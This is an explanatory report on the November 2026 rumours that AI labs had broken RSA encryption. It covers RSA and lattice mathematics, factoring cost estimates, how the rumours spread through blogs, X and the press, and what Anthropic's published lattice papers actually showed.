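# The November 2026 rumors that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken RSA encryption

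## RSA encryption and what breaking it would mean

In November 2026, posts on Reddit, X and elsewhere claimed that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a way to break RSA, the encryption system used in much of online banking, shopping and software signing. On 5 December, the two companies confirmed in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet." The companies did not name RSA, and as of 6 December nobody has published or demonstrated a break of it.

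RSA is named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who published it in 1977. Before the 1970s, practically all encryption required the sender and receiver to share a secret key in advance, which meant meeting in person or trusting a courier. A public-key system such as RSA removes that requirement. Each user has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which stays secret. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key opens it. The mathematician Clifford Cocks had described a similar system in 1973 in an internal document at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which kept this major discovery classified for 24 years, until 1997.

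### A key small enough to work by hand

An RSA key starts from two prime numbers, p and q. The usual textbook example uses p = 61 and q = 53. Their product, n = 3233, is the public number. The owner also chooses a public exponent, here e = 17, and publishes the pair (3233, 17). The size of a key is the length of its public number in binary digits, or bits. RSA-2048, the common minimum today, has a public number of 2048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits.

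To find the private exponent, d, the owner uses the primes to compute (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60 × 52 = 3120, then looks for a number whose product with 17 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3120. That number is 2753, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. Euclid's algorithm finds d almost at once, even when the numbers have hundreds of digits.

Suppose the message is the number 65. The sender raises 65 to the 17th power and keeps only the remainder on division by 3233. This takes five short multiplications if the sender reduces to the remainder at every step: squaring 65 gives 992, squaring again gives 1232, then 1547, then 789, and 789 × 65 leaves 2790. The sender transmits 2790. The owner of the key raises 2790 to the power 2753, again keeping only remainders, and gets back 65. Number theory guarantees that the two exponents undo each other for every message smaller than n. An eavesdropper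 sees 2790, 17 and 3233, and lacks only d. (Real systems add random padding to the message, and mostly use RSA to send a short one-time key for some faster cipher.)

Signatures use the same arithmetic with the exponents swapped. The owner computes a short number called a hash from a document, raises it to the private exponent and attaches the result. If the hash were 2790, the signature would be 65, and anyone could check it by raising 65 to the 17th power and getting 2790. Browsers check a signature like this when they connect to a bank, and phones check one before they install an update. Someone who could forge signatures could pass off a fake banking site or a malicious update as genuine.

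An outsider who factors n, that is, finds its two primes, can work out the private key. In the example, factoring 3233 gives 61 and 53, which give 3120, and the outsider can then repeat the owner's calculation of the private exponent. Numbers this small are trivial to factor, since dividing 3233 by 2, 3, 5 and the following primes in turn reaches 53 on the sixteenth try. Anyone who knows d can also quickly factor n. Whether an attacker could read RSA messages without finding either d or the factors is an open question. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman acknowledged in their original paper that they had no proof that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring. Still, factoring is the most promising published attack on a large, properly made key.

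### What it costs to factor a large number

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it is because decades of searching have turned up no fast method that runs on an ordinary computer. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a commentary from September, warns that no known principle stops someone from finding such a method tomorrow. Even resolving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, might not settle the matter. If the answer is yes, a polynomial-time factoring algorithm exists, though it might be too slow to use. If the answer is no, factoring could still turn out to be easy, because nobody has shown that it is among the hardest of these problems.

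What cryptographers have instead of a proof is an estimate for the best method on record. For large keys that is the number field sieve, which dates from 1990, and its approximate cost is

exp(1.923 (ln n)^(1/3) (ln ln n)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm, exp(x) means e to the power x, and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The estimate is heuristic, meaning that it relies on plausible but unproved assumptions, and it ignores lower-order terms. It is also asymptotic: it describes how the cost grows as keys become ever larger. It does not translate directly into hours or dollars, so the useful thing to take from it is the ratio between two sizes.

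The largest RSA challenge number factored in public has 896 bits, which makes it a natural baseline for comparison. RSA Security published the challenge numbers, each the product of two secret primes, from 1991 as a test of factoring ability. An Anthropic engineer set the 896-bit record in 2026 with help from the company's model Claude, by coordinating computing capacity rather than by finding a new algorithm, according to an account of MIT Technology Review's reporting in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The exponent in the formula is about 56.74 for 896 bits, 60.14 for 1024 bits and 81.02 for 2048 bits. Subtracting the exponents shows that a 1024-bit key is e^3.40, or about 30, times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2048-bit key is e^24.28, or about 35 billion, times as hard.

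The formula's estimates are fairly accurate for small increases in the size of the number. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues, 2020) reported factoring challenge numbers of 795 and 829 bits with the sieve. Emmanuel Thomé, one of that team, said in a 2024 talk, *Large-scale computational records for public-key cryptography*, that these took roughly 1000 and 2900 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). The larger number therefore took 2.9 times as much computing time, compared with 2.7 times by the formula. Thomé expected the next challenge number, at 862 bits, to take "roughly three times" as much as the 829-bit one, as quoted in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke*, while the formula gives 2.6 times.

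But the formula leaves out improvements in software. Factoring a 768-bit number took about 1500 core-years in 2009, while factoring a larger, 795-bit number ten years later took only 1000. The drop came more from better software than from faster chips. On a closely related problem, Thomé and colleagues ran their newer program on the same hardware as an earlier record and found it about three times as efficient. Gains of that size matter when a calculation is barely feasible, but they are far too small to close a gap of 35 billion.

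The 829-bit record took 2900 core-years. Scaling up from that with the formula gives around 600,000 core-years for a 1024-bit key and nearly 7 × 10¹⁴ for a 2048-bit key. A million cores would need about seven months to break the 1024-bit key and some 700 million years to break the 2048-bit key.

Thomé would not endorse that last figure. He told his audience that existing software can support estimates up to about 1024 bits, and that beyond that "all bets are off," because the terms that everyone drops from the formula come from a series that diverges at every practical key size. This is a good objection, and nobody should quote the work needed to break RSA-2048 to two digits. But even if the estimate were a million times too high, the same million cores would still need about 700 years. More worryingly, Thomé also doubted that the true difficulty of factoring follows such an odd formula,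 and he did not rule out a breakthrough.

### What "RSA is broken" can mean

A headline that RSA is broken could refer to several events that do not all threaten the same things. Their effects on a bank's website illustrate the differences.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends its public key in a file called a certificate. A certificate authority, a company that browsers trust, has signed the certificate to confirm that the key belongs to the bank. The browser uses the key to check the site's own signature, and the two sides agree on a new secret key that encrypts the rest of the session. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2021) cited a July 2020 count in which 90% of certificates used RSA keys, though the share has probably fallen since. They also noted that TLS 1.3, the latest version of the protocol behind the browser's padlock, requires a different technique, Diffie-Hellman,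 for agreeing on the session key.

On an up-to-date banking site, RSA is used to verify the bank's identity, and other algorithms encrypt the traffic. An attacker who factored the bank's RSA key and could intercept its customers' connections could pose as the bank and collect passwords as people typed them. The attacker could not use the key to decrypt recordings of past sessions unless the site ran an older system in which RSA encrypts the session key.

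Of the possible discoveries, a polynomial-time factoring algorithm would matter most to mathematicians, but it might not endanger the bank. "Polynomial time" means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. An algorithm that took b³ steps to factor a b-bit key would need about 8.6 billion steps for a 2048-bit key, which a laptop could do in seconds. One that took b¹⁰ steps would also be polynomial, but it would need about 10³³ steps, too many for any computer. An algorithm could also make factoring much faster in practice without running in polynomial time. If the constant in the number field sieve's formula fell from 1.923 to 1, the number of steps would still outgrow every polynomial, so no theorist would call factoring "easy." Yet on paper, a 2048-bit key would then take some 300,000 times less computation to factor than the 829-bit number factored in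 2020.

When most people hear that RSA has been broken, they imagine an affordable attack on RSA-2048, by whatever method, which would endanger the bank directly. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab Gain* (Tangermann, 2026) described this form of the rumor at the end of November. The extent of the danger would depend on the attack's price. At a hundred dollars a key, ordinary criminals could attack every RSA site. At a hundred million dollars a key, the bank's own certificate would hardly be worth attacking, since it expires within months. A certificate authority's key would be a more worthwhile target, because it can stay in service for many years and whoever holds it can issue convincing certificates for any site, including banks that do not use RSA themselves.

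A new factoring method could be much faster than the number field sieve and still be too slow to break RSA in practice. A millionfold speedup at 2048 bits would be the biggest advance in factoring for decades, but by the estimate above, an attacker would still need nearly 700 million core-years per key. The result would be theoretical and the bank would be safe from it, though its engineers would have good reason to replace RSA sooner in case someone improved the method further. MIT Technology Review's version of the rumor, as summarized by Newsroom America, was that factoring may be "far easier than previously thought," which could describe either this kind of speedup or one large enough to make RSA unsafe. Something similar has already happened to systems other than RSA. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new line of attack on two newer encryption standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’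 discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that it posed no immediate threat.

The fall of 1024-bit keys would be much less surprising. Standards bodies moved their minimum to 2048 bits long ago, and breaking a 1024-bit key would take an estimated 600,000 core-years, a large project for a government or a cloud company but one that requires no new mathematics. A bank's public website would not be affected, because RSA keys in current use are about 2,000 bits or longer, according to Scientific American. The risk would be to systems that still use the short keys, such as old equipment that nobody has updated, and a bank may well have some. A true report that "RSA-1024 is broken" would therefore matter to the bank's maintenance staff, but it would imply almost nothing about the security of the website's 2048-bit key, which by the formula is more than a billion times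 harder to break.

Flaws in how particular devices make their keys are the only item on this list with real victims so far. America 2.0's *RSA Encryption* (2026), an online tracker of claims about RSA, gives two main cases. In one, researchers in 2012 recovered the private keys of tens of thousands of network devices, mostly routers, firewalls and similar boxes, that had generated their keys with too little randomness. Different devices sometimes picked the same prime. For example, the textbook key 3233 = 61 × 53 shares a prime with the key 2867 = 61 × 47. Euclid's algorithm finds the common factor, 61, in a few steps from the two public numbers alone, which breaks both keys. The procedure remains quick for primes of 300 digits.

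The other case came in 2017, when a team from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced a flaw, known as ROCA, in a software library from the chipmaker Infineon. The library generated primes of a restricted form, which made it practical to factor both 1024-bit and 2048-bit keys from the affected smartcards and security chips. The shortcut worked only on keys made from such primes, so RSA keys made properly elsewhere were as strong as before.

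A flaw of this type would endanger the bank only if the bank had made its key with the faulty product. The danger would then be immediate, and the bank would need a new key from a sound generator. Cook, in a blog post on key sizes, calls implementation flaws the weakest link in RSA, a greater risk than the factoring of large numbers, and the record supports this. An AI system that was good at finding such flaws could recover many real keys without any advance in factoring. However, the companies' joint statement of 5 December places the weaknesses "in the underlying mathematics," which suggests that they do not lie in faulty devices, though it does not specify which mathematics.

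### Quantum computers and the alternatives to RSA

Even before the rumor, RSA was expected to become breakable eventually. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered an algorithm that factors numbers in polynomial time, with a modest exponent, but it needs a quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles or circuits. Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For example, the powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the sequence repeats, so its period is four. Half the period gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number of 617 digits, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find by any known method, but a large enough quantum computer could find it efficiently. Nobody has yet built one large enough to threaten real keys. In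 2024, Thomé expected that none would solve a significant factoring challenge for at least a few decades. Governments plan for an earlier date, partly because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once the machine exists. The November rumor was more alarming because it concerned attacks that would need no quantum computer.

Elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main family of public-key systems in use, relies on the discrete logarithm problem rather than factoring. It uses points on a curve and a rule for "adding" two points to get a third. Adding a starting point to itself k times is quick even when k is enormous, but recovering k from the result seems to be very hard. *The State of the Art in Integer Factoring and Breaking Public-Key Cryptography* lists this problem, factoring, and an older version of the discrete logarithm problem as the three on which essentially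 all public-key cryptography in common use relies. Much of the Diffie-Hellman key agreement on the web now uses elliptic curves, and many sites also sign with them. The number field sieve does not work against the standard curves, so their keys can be much shorter. A 256-bit key gives about the same security as a 3072-bit RSA key. A new way of factoring on ordinary computers would not automatically carry over to elliptic curves, but Shor's algorithm would break both them and RSA.

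Post-quantum cryptography consists of public-key systems that run on ordinary phones and servers but are meant to withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST has standardized several, and two come up often in this story: ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rest on structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the attacker's task is roughly to find the grid point closest to a given spot. A structured lattice has extra algebraic regularity, which keeps the keys small and the arithmetic fast but also gives an attacker more patterns to exploit. Anthropic and OpenAI said that their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. But the hardness of lattice problems, like that of factoring, is an assumption, and newer systems have been tested for less time. According to AI Frontiers, researchers broke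 SIKE, a candidate built on a different kind of mathematics, in 2022 with about an hour of computing on a standard PC, after it had passed early rounds of NIST's evaluation.

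## The rumor: anonymous posts, second-hand testimony and unnamed sources

The rumor about RSA goes back to October 2026, when a post on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, asked why cryptography was missing from a list of 376 mathematics papers that OpenAI had published. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), the post also mentioned sources who suggested that the big AI companies had begun discreetly testing whether their newest internal models could break important cryptographic protocols.

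A gap in a list of papers is weak evidence, because the companies might never have looked for attacks, might have looked and found nothing, or might have found something and withheld it. If the sources were right, the companies had looked, which leaves the last two explanations. Birch reviewed the public record and concluded that AI had made some progress on the mathematics needed to break everyday cryptography, "but not yet where it matters most."

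### Four claims in ten days

Anonymous posts began to appear in mid-November. Alex Thorn, head of research at the cryptocurrency firm Galaxy, traced the main ones. The first, on 15 November, was about elliptic curves, and one on 20 November was about a lattice problem. On 21 November somebody wrote that a polynomial-time factoring algorithm was close, in a post that drew 2.6 million views. By 24 November the claim was that P equals NP. That same day, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI research, was working out what would follow if the RSA rumors were true. The story also spread on Reddit, but the posts that can be traced are mainly on X, where America 2.0 also describes it spreading from October on.

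These are four different claims. Elliptic-curve and lattice cryptography rely on problems other than factoring, and a proof that P equals NP might yield no usable algorithm. Only the 21 November post directly concerned RSA, but its author described the algorithm only as close to finished. About a week later, people were saying that a lab had cracked RSA-2048.

The lattice post may have stemmed from a real event, a closed meeting of cryptographers at MIT on 17 November. 科技日报's *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that the AI industry commentator Andrew Curran noticed a change to the schedule on the meeting's website. A session on interpreting Anthropic's results had been renamed as a plain discussion. Curran guessed that Anthropic had made a large advance in theoretical cryptanalysis, and on 30 November the company did publish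 papers on lattices. A leak from the meeting would explain why somebody wrote about a lattice problem three days later. But nobody has shown a connection, and a leak about lattices would not explain the factoring post the day after that.

### What Scott Aaronson knew

Readers had no way to judge the people behind the anonymous posts, but Aaronson, a prominent theorist who once worked for OpenAI, put his own name to what he had heard. He wrote about the rumor in a comment on 24 November and in a full post the next day. He said he was answering commenters on his blog who had asked him directly.

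In the parts of that post that America 2.0 quotes, Aaronson predicted that some future algorithms "will break currently deployed cryptosystems." He wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources," that the AI labs were "sitting on one or more bombshells in that area." He was "much, much less confident" about what the bombshells were, and he did not want to be responsible for spreading unverified rumors.

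The first of these statements is a forecast, and the second is a report about the present. A reader who combined them would conclude that the labs already had an algorithm that breaks systems in use, which Aaronson had not claimed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk looks in hindsight like a misinterpretation of Aaronson. That is probably true of the talk after 25 November, but it cannot explain the factoring claim, which was on X four days earlier. MIT Technology Review, whose story Newsroom America summarized, also dated the start of the speculation to Aaronson's post, putting it about ten days too late.

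News sites soon attributed the factoring claim to Aaronson himself. On 26 November, BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) opened by reporting, on the basis of several sources, that Aaronson had claimed OpenAI or Anthropic might have a polynomial-time factoring method that needs no quantum computer. A day later, EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reported that he had rejected the rumors. He went on to write that he had heard such rumors and could neither confirm nor dismiss them, which fits neither report. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) had come closer to his position on the evening of 25 November. Its reporters had also looked for public confirmation of a polynomial-time factoring algorithm at either company and found none.

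According to BigGo Finance, some people thought the factoring story probably came from six AI-generated mathematics papers that Google Research had published. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, explained that the papers contain no faster attack. They prove, without relying on unproven assumptions, how long the existing number field sieve takes, which does not change the recommended key lengths. People could easily have left out these details when repeating on X that an AI had a new result on factoring. This explanation is still a guess, and it does not account for why the rumor named OpenAI and Anthropic instead of Google.

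On 27 November, Aaronson narrowed his claim. He wrote that he now had "specific information" that the labs would soon release "a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis," but that it would pose no imminent danger to any system in use. On the rumors of dangerous breaks, America 2.0 quotes him as writing, "I don't have any specific, actionable information there."

According to 科技日报, he still took those rumors seriously because earlier rumors about the labs' mathematical breakthroughs had mostly turned out to be correct. He also thought it would be something like a miracle if every existing protocol survived an attack by the new AI mathematicians intact.

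The first reason is a good one for believing that the labs had found something, but a good record for rumors about theorems does not make a result on factoring more likely than one on elliptic curves or lattices. The second is an expectation about cryptography as a whole. Someone could fully share it without knowing whether RSA would be among the systems to fail, or whether anyone had yet found the flaw.

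### How the press reported it

Nature covered the story on 26 November under a headline about whether AI had just cracked internet encryption. According to America 2.0, Nature reported that "the rumours could not be confirmed." The article also explained why a polynomial-time method can still be too slow to use. Tangermann, who drew on the Nature article four days later, was somewhat less careful. He described polynomial time as a standard that makes such problems "feasibly breakable," although he added that experts disagree about what an algorithm of this kind could do in practice.

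Nature also quoted Yu Yu, a cryptography researcher at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, on what companies should do "if they really have a practical attack." Many of the expert comments that November were likewise informed opinions about what would follow from a break, and added no evidence that one had occurred.

The Guardian's story of 28 November shows the effect at its strongest. The headline was "AI labs sitting on 'bombshell' revelations that could cause global chaos, experts warn." The text acknowledged that no AI company had made any concrete announcement about encryption. A Chinese summary by 南 (2026), in *AI或已攻破密码学核心难题*, sets out who the experts were and what each contributed:

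- Aaronson repeated that he had heard credible rumors from several reliable sources.
- The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy asked why nobody was talking publicly about the problem on which the world's electronic secrets depend. Some academics, he said, had begun to suspect that AI companies had solved it and were keeping quiet because the consequences were so alarming.
- Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, compared timetables. Governments had been planning to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption in about 2032, whereas AI might have an effect within months or a year or two.
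- Alan Woodward, of the University of Surrey, pointed out that people would still have to check any proof and then turn it into a working attack, so encryption would not collapse by the weekend. He advised organizations to get ready to change their systems quickly.

The article also reported that Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, was worried about the encryption that finance relies on and had urged AI companies to be very careful about releasing more capable models.

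Of these five people, only Aaronson claimed to have sources. Du Sautoy was arguing from silence, much as Aaronson's blog had in October, and the other three were discussing consequences. 南 nevertheless gave the summary a headline that means "AI may already have cracked a core problem of cryptography." The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026) went further on the same day. It turned Aaronson's second-hand report, then three days old, into a claim that leading experts in general "believe" the companies are withholding major discoveries that will disrupt a cornerstone of global finance once they come out.

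MIT Technology Review's story on 30 November was more restrained. According to the fuller retelling, Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), the magazine found no evidence beyond rumors for a polynomial-time factoring algorithm, but thought recent events gave the rumors some credibility: an Anthropic mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, an Anthropic engineer had set the 896-bit factoring record with Claude's help, and Google DeepMind's agents had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA systems.

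Results like these are a reason not to dismiss the rumor, because they show that AI can now do mathematics that people had expected to take decades. But a new factoring method would be a separate achievement. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how the primes are distributed, and according to America 2.0, nobody has shown that its proof makes factoring faster. Past results of that type have mainly helped mathematicians prove how fast existing methods run.

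### The weekend before the papers

While the Guardian's story was circulating, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis posted a link to a page on the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 cryptographers who advise on disclosing advances in cryptanalysis. The page was for a statement the group had not yet published. Many people took this as a sign that major news was coming. Weis later said that the group has no official connection to Anthropic.

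Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptography professor and a member of the group, complained that weekend of a "steady stream of speculation on social media about AI labs breaking cryptography," as quoted by Tangermann. He wrote that some of the speculation was exaggerated and some was simply wrong, but he did not specify which rumors were wrong. As 科技日报 noted, he did not deny that the labs had made advances. His remarks were among the more useful public ones that week because he was one of the few people commenting who probably knew what was about to appear.

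Elon Musk then gave the RSA version its most famous endorsement. Asked about the rumor that a lab had cracked RSA-2048, he wrote that he had heard it "from a few people." Musk runs an AI developer and could well know people with inside information, but the factoring post had been on X, which he also owns, for a week, and millions had seen it. His remark doesn't indicate whether those few people were insiders or readers of X.

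On 29 November, Christine Lemmer-Webber (2026), a programmer who helped write the standard behind the social network Mastodon, posted that she was hearing "through various channels" of a coming breakthrough that would affect RSA keys. She made clear that this was rumor, but recommended that people check their infrastructure and move from RSA to elliptic curves, which she considered a good idea in any case.

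That same Sunday, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had received a briefing on Anthropic's work, posted the first evidence that outsiders could check, a hash of a paper's title. A hash is a short number computed from a text. Someone who publishes one can later reveal the text to prove they had it at the time, and in principle nobody can recover the text from the hash alone. But Hoskinson had added no random characters to the title, so anyone could guess a title, compute its hash and compare the two. On Monday morning, Michael DeBono found the title this way with the help of two AI models. It begins "Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms for Integral Lattices." The paper was about lattices, and its attack needed a quantum computer.

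Unnamed sources gave the press similar accounts that day. Three people told Reuters that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, but did not say whether the discovery posed an immediate threat or how easily it could be adapted for practical use. A US government source told New Scientist that the work was theoretical. *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'* (Constantin, 2026) collected these reports and comments from two named cryptographers. Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT, a member of the review group, did not expect the result to threaten today's encryption. Nadim Kobeissi, who created the encrypted chat app Cryptocat, announced that he had a copy of the result. He called it "very significant" and wrote that it "does not concern RSA," adding that the RSA rumor had been silly to begin with.

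Kobeissi's testimony was far better than Musk's, because he had the document and anyone could check his description within hours. The description was accurate, but it covered only the result that Anthropic was about to publish. He could not rule out that Anthropic or OpenAI had other unpublished results, and it later turned out that both did. The RSA rumor was still circulating on Monday morning, when Germany's federal cybersecurity agency announced that it was reviewing the claim.

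Anthropic released its papers that evening. Earlier that day, Aaronson had confirmed in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that this was the theoretical breakthrough he had been hinting at. He had no specific information about whether the labs had anything more dangerous, only many rumors "whose chain of custody I can't trace." He compared himself to a man asked about a closed bag. The man had heard meowing and was almost certain the bag held a cat. He had also heard that it held venomous snakes and live Ebola, but did not know how much to believe that.

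By then he had plenty of critics. The Financial Times had called his post "very annoying," and one man on X wanted his university to fire him. In the post *Cryptopocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht described the affair as irresponsible rumor-mongering. He pointed out that people still use RSA 32 years after Shor's algorithm because nobody has built a quantum computer able to break it. This is a fair reply to alarm over the lattice papers, but it doesn't address the factoring rumor, which concerned ordinary computers.

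Aaronson's defense was that he had refused to lie when people asked him a direct question. He separated what he was sure of from what he had heard, and the part he was sure of proved correct. Other people dropped that distinction in their headlines, and after 26 November he could have foreseen that they would. But the factoring rumor had reached millions before he wrote his post, and his second post probably calmed more readers than it frightened. He also wondered why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumors started, given that it posed no imminent threat.

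### After the papers

The matter looked closed for about a day. On 1 December, Martin counted the claims of an RSA break among the false rumors of the previous two weeks. A reporter for 科技日报 was more careful, observing that the papers had confirmed part of what Aaronson had heard and left open whether the labs had found anything that posed an immediate danger.

On 30 November, The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet." int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a blog post that collects the week's statements, lists the fields he warned about: integer factorization, discrete logarithms, lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability.

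The list matches the four anonymous claims one for one. Elliptic-curve systems rest on a discrete logarithm problem, and satisfiability, a type of logic puzzle, is the standard example of the problems that a proof of P = NP would make solvable in polynomial time. The match doesn't confirm the claims, because these are the obvious fields to name, whether for a research manager listing the mathematics that matters to cryptography or for a stranger inventing a rumor. An order to stop work also fits a company that fears finding an attack about as well as one that has found one.

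On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, and speculation returned to elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, read the advisory as a sign that attacks using ordinary computers might have weakened P-256 and Curve25519, two of the most widely used curves. Kobeissi disagreed, pointing out that the agency had dropped P-256 from its own list of approved algorithms a decade earlier, so its absence from the new advice was weak evidence of anything recent.

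The next day, the security writer Bruce Schneier posted: "I just heard from a reliable source that ECC P-256 was broken." He immediately warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They call a system broken once an attack beats its promised level of security, even if the attack is too expensive for anyone to carry out. He did not know the details. His claim is second-hand and rests on a single unnamed source, so it is no better in form than what Musk had offered for RSA. However, it fits better with the announcements Google and Mozilla made the same day that their browsers would move away from P-256. Companies do not lightly inconvenience their users over a rumor, although the NSA's advice would have been reason enough for the move.

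Also around 3 December, the Financial Times reported that private findings at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the government warnings. According to Mowshowitz, these findings are distinct from the published lattice papers. The Financial Times report contains the most direct testimony about RSA so far. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic and six other firms back faster encryption upgrades* (2026), which relies on The Decoder's account of the report, two people with knowledge of the research said RSA-2048 was unaffected at the time of reporting. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said on the record that the findings concerned other encryption methods already in use.

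The two sources are anonymous, and their words have been retold twice. They may also have wanted to calm people down. Still, they claimed knowledge of the research itself, which nobody who spread the RSA rumor ever did, and they were supported by a named official who would be embarrassed to be wrong. The main limit is that they described RSA as unaffected only at the time of reporting, 3 December, which doesn't rule out that the labs' next result will affect it.

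New rumors kept arriving. Mowshowitz records that Musk issued a warning early on 3 December and wrote a day later that there was "no immediate risk." On 4 December, Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive, claimed as a joke that there was a proof of P = BQP. This would mean that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time any problem that quantum computers can. That includes factoring, which would then be within their reach, at least in theory. Chen flatly denied it, but factoring could be easy on ordinary computers even if P and BQP are different.

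### How much the hearsay was worth

Nobody outside the labs can tell how many independent sources are behind the RSA claim. Aaronson had several sources for his bombshells, but did not vouch for any rumor that RSA was among them. Musk cited a few people, and Lemmer-Webber cited various channels. These sources may overlap, or may all trace back to one post on X.

Independent reports are stronger evidence than reports that share a source. Suppose a skeptic starts with odds of 1 to 100 that a lab can break RSA-2048, and that an informed person is three times as likely to report a break if the lab can do it as if it cannot. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 27, which brings the probability to about 21%. If all three people heard the story from the same informant, their reports multiply the odds only by 3, and the probability is about 3%. If the informant was a stranger who made it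 up, the reports are not evidence of a break. Without a record of how the story had passed from person to person, a reader in November could not tell which case applied, and Musk's joining in did not help.

The people who claimed direct knowledge agree more closely with one another, and their accounts match what the companies later published or admitted. Hoskinson had received a briefing, Kobeissi had a copy of the paper, and the sources for Reuters, New Scientist and the Financial Times claimed to know about the work. None of them reported a break of RSA, and those who mentioned RSA said it was unaffected.

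Another reason to discount the rumor as a whole is that the four anonymous claims together covered nearly all the public-key cryptography in use, so if the labs had found anything, one of the claims was likely to look prophetic. The lattice claim did, although the published attack is theoretical. The elliptic-curve claim of 15 November may yet look prophetic too. If it does, people who followed Lemmer-Webber's well-meant advice will have moved from a system that was holding up to one that was not. Nothing has come of the P = NP claim.

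The vaguest claim, that the labs were holding back discoveries about cryptanalysis, was the most accurate. Aaronson had been virtually certain of it, and the two companies' statement of 5 December confirmed it. A day later, Constantin (2026) relayed an Axios report that AI labs had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption if they had more computing power. So the people who insisted in November that there was nothing behind the rumors were also wrong. No witness has yet come forward for the factoring algorithm, the claim that drew 2.6 million views.

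## The published mathematics: Anthropic's lattice papers and other theory results

A published factoring algorithm would be better evidence than any witness, because mathematicians anywhere could check it. They can check the four lattice papers that Anthropic released on 30 November, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Papers Find Theoretical Weakness in Some Post-Quantum Systems* (2026) pointed out that these papers give no way to break 2048-bit RSA.

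The papers give some idea of what Anthropic's models could do in cryptanalysis that month. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company used unreleased versions of Claude and sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. The main paper weakens the theory behind the post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and the other three strengthen the case for a slower alternative.

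### Lattices with and without structure

In two dimensions, finding the lattice point closest to a given spot is like finding the floor-tile corner closest to a dropped coin. Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* (2026) explains that the problem seems to be very hard in several hundred dimensions, and that for a long time nobody had a fast quantum method for it either. In August 2024, NIST made the lattice-based schemes ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards.

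Cryptographers usually state the problem as a set of equations with small errors, called learning with errors, or LWE. Suppose the secret is x = 3 and y = 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The owner publishes the equation 4x + 7y = 14. The correct answer is 13, the remainder of 12 + 35 = 47, but the owner has added an error of 1. A second equation, 9x + 2y = 2, is too low by 1. School algebra would recover the secret from the correct equations, but the published ones give x = 5 and y = 4. With a few more equations, a computer could find the secret by testing all 289 possible pairs, but real systems have at least 512 unknowns. Together, the correct answers are a point of a lattice, and the published answers are a spot close to it.

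In an unstructured lattice, the coefficients (here 4, 7, 9 and 2) are all independent random numbers. With 512 equations in 512 unknowns, there are 262,144 of them. In a structured lattice, most of the coefficients follow from a few. Each row shifts the previous one along a place and moves its last number to the front with the sign flipped, so 4, 7, 9, 2 is followed by −2, 4, 7, 9 and then by −9, −2, 4, 7. These rows form a square block, and the length of each row is the ring degree, n. The standards use a module lattice, which is a square grid of such blocks, with the rank, k, giving the number of blocks along each side. ML-KEM-512 has a grid of two by two blocks, each of degree 256.

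The regularity shortens the keys. A public key takes 800 bytes in ML-KEM-512 and 9,616 bytes in FrodoKEM-640, an unstructured system of similar strength. Aaronson recalled that years ago he asked people why they wouldn't just accept the larger keys to lower the risk of a clever attack, and never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

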